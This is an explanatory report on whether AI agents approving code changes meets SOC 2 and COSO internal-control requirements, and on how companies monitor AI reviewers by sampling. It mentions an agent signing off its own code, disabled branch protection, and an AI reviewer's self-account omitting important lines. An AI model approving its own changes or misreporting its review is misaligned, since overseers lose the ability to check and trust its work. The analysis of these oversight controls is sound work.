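BDO reports that COSO, which publishes a widely used internal control framework, considers a company to be relying on AI if it depends on the output without adequately redoing or independently checking the work. For example, a company relies on AI if AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them from its output alone, but not if the manager repeats the matching. By this test, an engineer who approves a change from an AI reviewer's summary is relying on AI even though a person signed. BDO says controls over access and changes to the AI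 system matter much more when a company relies on AI.

According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, COSO's guidance bases the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties on the risk of each use, which is close to the argument for risk tiers. But the guidance from KPMG, BDO and Deloitte concerns financial reporting and doesn't settle whether an agent's approval satisfies SOC 2.

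UnderDefense's *SOC 2 for AI-Native Products*, a notice for a session with the accounting firm Boulay, says that auditors often expect to see people reviewing code and approving changes. Its examples of practices that bypass controls include an agent signing off its own code and branch protection being disabled "just this once". UnderDefense sells compliance help, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

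Intercom, which uses automated approval, says it consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system, to confirm that its reviews and evidence met SOC 2 and other standards. It doesn't quote Schellman's conclusion or say that a completed audit covered these approvals. Intercom also argues that an auditor needs the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved a change, but COSO's distinction suggests that for an AI approval, the auditor would also need to know who could alter the AI reviewer and whether anyone had.

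Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2 throughout its trial, but doesn't name an auditor. It reports that 52% of approvals under its old rule had no documentation, whereas every change now has a written risk assessment. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, so an auditor can check the quotations. But the assessment is still the model's account of its own decision, and it may leave out an important line.

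Rewind has prepared more for an audit than either of the other companies describes. Its staff matched each relevant control with the evidence for it and assessed 13 ways the system could fail. If an agent wrote a change, a person must merge it. North treats this as separation of duties, but the person who merges the change could be the one who asked for it, and may not have read it. North doesn't report an auditor's verdict.

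In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asks other Vanta users whether anyone has passed an audit without human approvers, and what evidence the auditor wanted. In *Handling compliance controls for pull request reviews in GitOps manifest repos*, another user describes a Vanta warning that appears whenever a release to a test environment merges automatically. Staff dismiss it by hand each time, and this habit could lead them to dismiss a warning about a real bypass.

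A SOC 2 report may contain little about how a company approves code. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* notes that coverage of secure software development has typically been limited, and predicts that clients and regulators will demand more. Report quality also varies. A Schellman director told the Journal of Accountancy, in *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. A customer who cares about separation should therefore read the change-management controls and the auditor's tests of them, and ask whether any approvals came from agents.

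### Checking automated approvals afterwards

A company that lets agents approve changes can have people review some of those changes later. Auditors call this a compensating control because it reduces a risk that the main control leaves open. A later review can't satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval before the merge, and reviewers find harm only after the change has taken effect.

Sampling can show that a reviewing agent has become unreliable, but only slowly. Suppose agents approve 500 changes a week, ten of them wrongly, and a person examines a random 25. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one bad approval. If the person recognises only half of the bad ones they see, the chance of finding any falls to 22%. Over four weeks that chance rises to just under two thirds, but by then 40 bad changes have gone live.

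Mirage's weekly review of every AI-approved change is much stronger than Rewind's formal review, which is quarterly and includes a sample of the AI reviewer's comments. Rewind does monitor incidents and reverts continuously. North reports well over 1,000 merges a month, about 40% of them eligible for approval by AI alone, so more than 1,200 such changes could merge between quarterly reviews. Reading comments is also a weak test for missed faults, because the AI reviewer doesn't comment on faults it hasn't noticed.

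North also reports that when people reviewed changes the AI reviewer had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. Rewind posts the AI's verdict on the pull request, so those people may have seen it before reaching their own. A better check would hide the AI's verdict until they had done so.

For an auditor to give the sample much weight, someone other than the changes' authors should draw it at random from the branch's history, not from the agent's log. The reviewer should record what they examined and what they found. The company needs to decide in advance what it will do after a bad approval. It could suspend automatic approval for that class of change and have people examine every similar change since the last clean sample.
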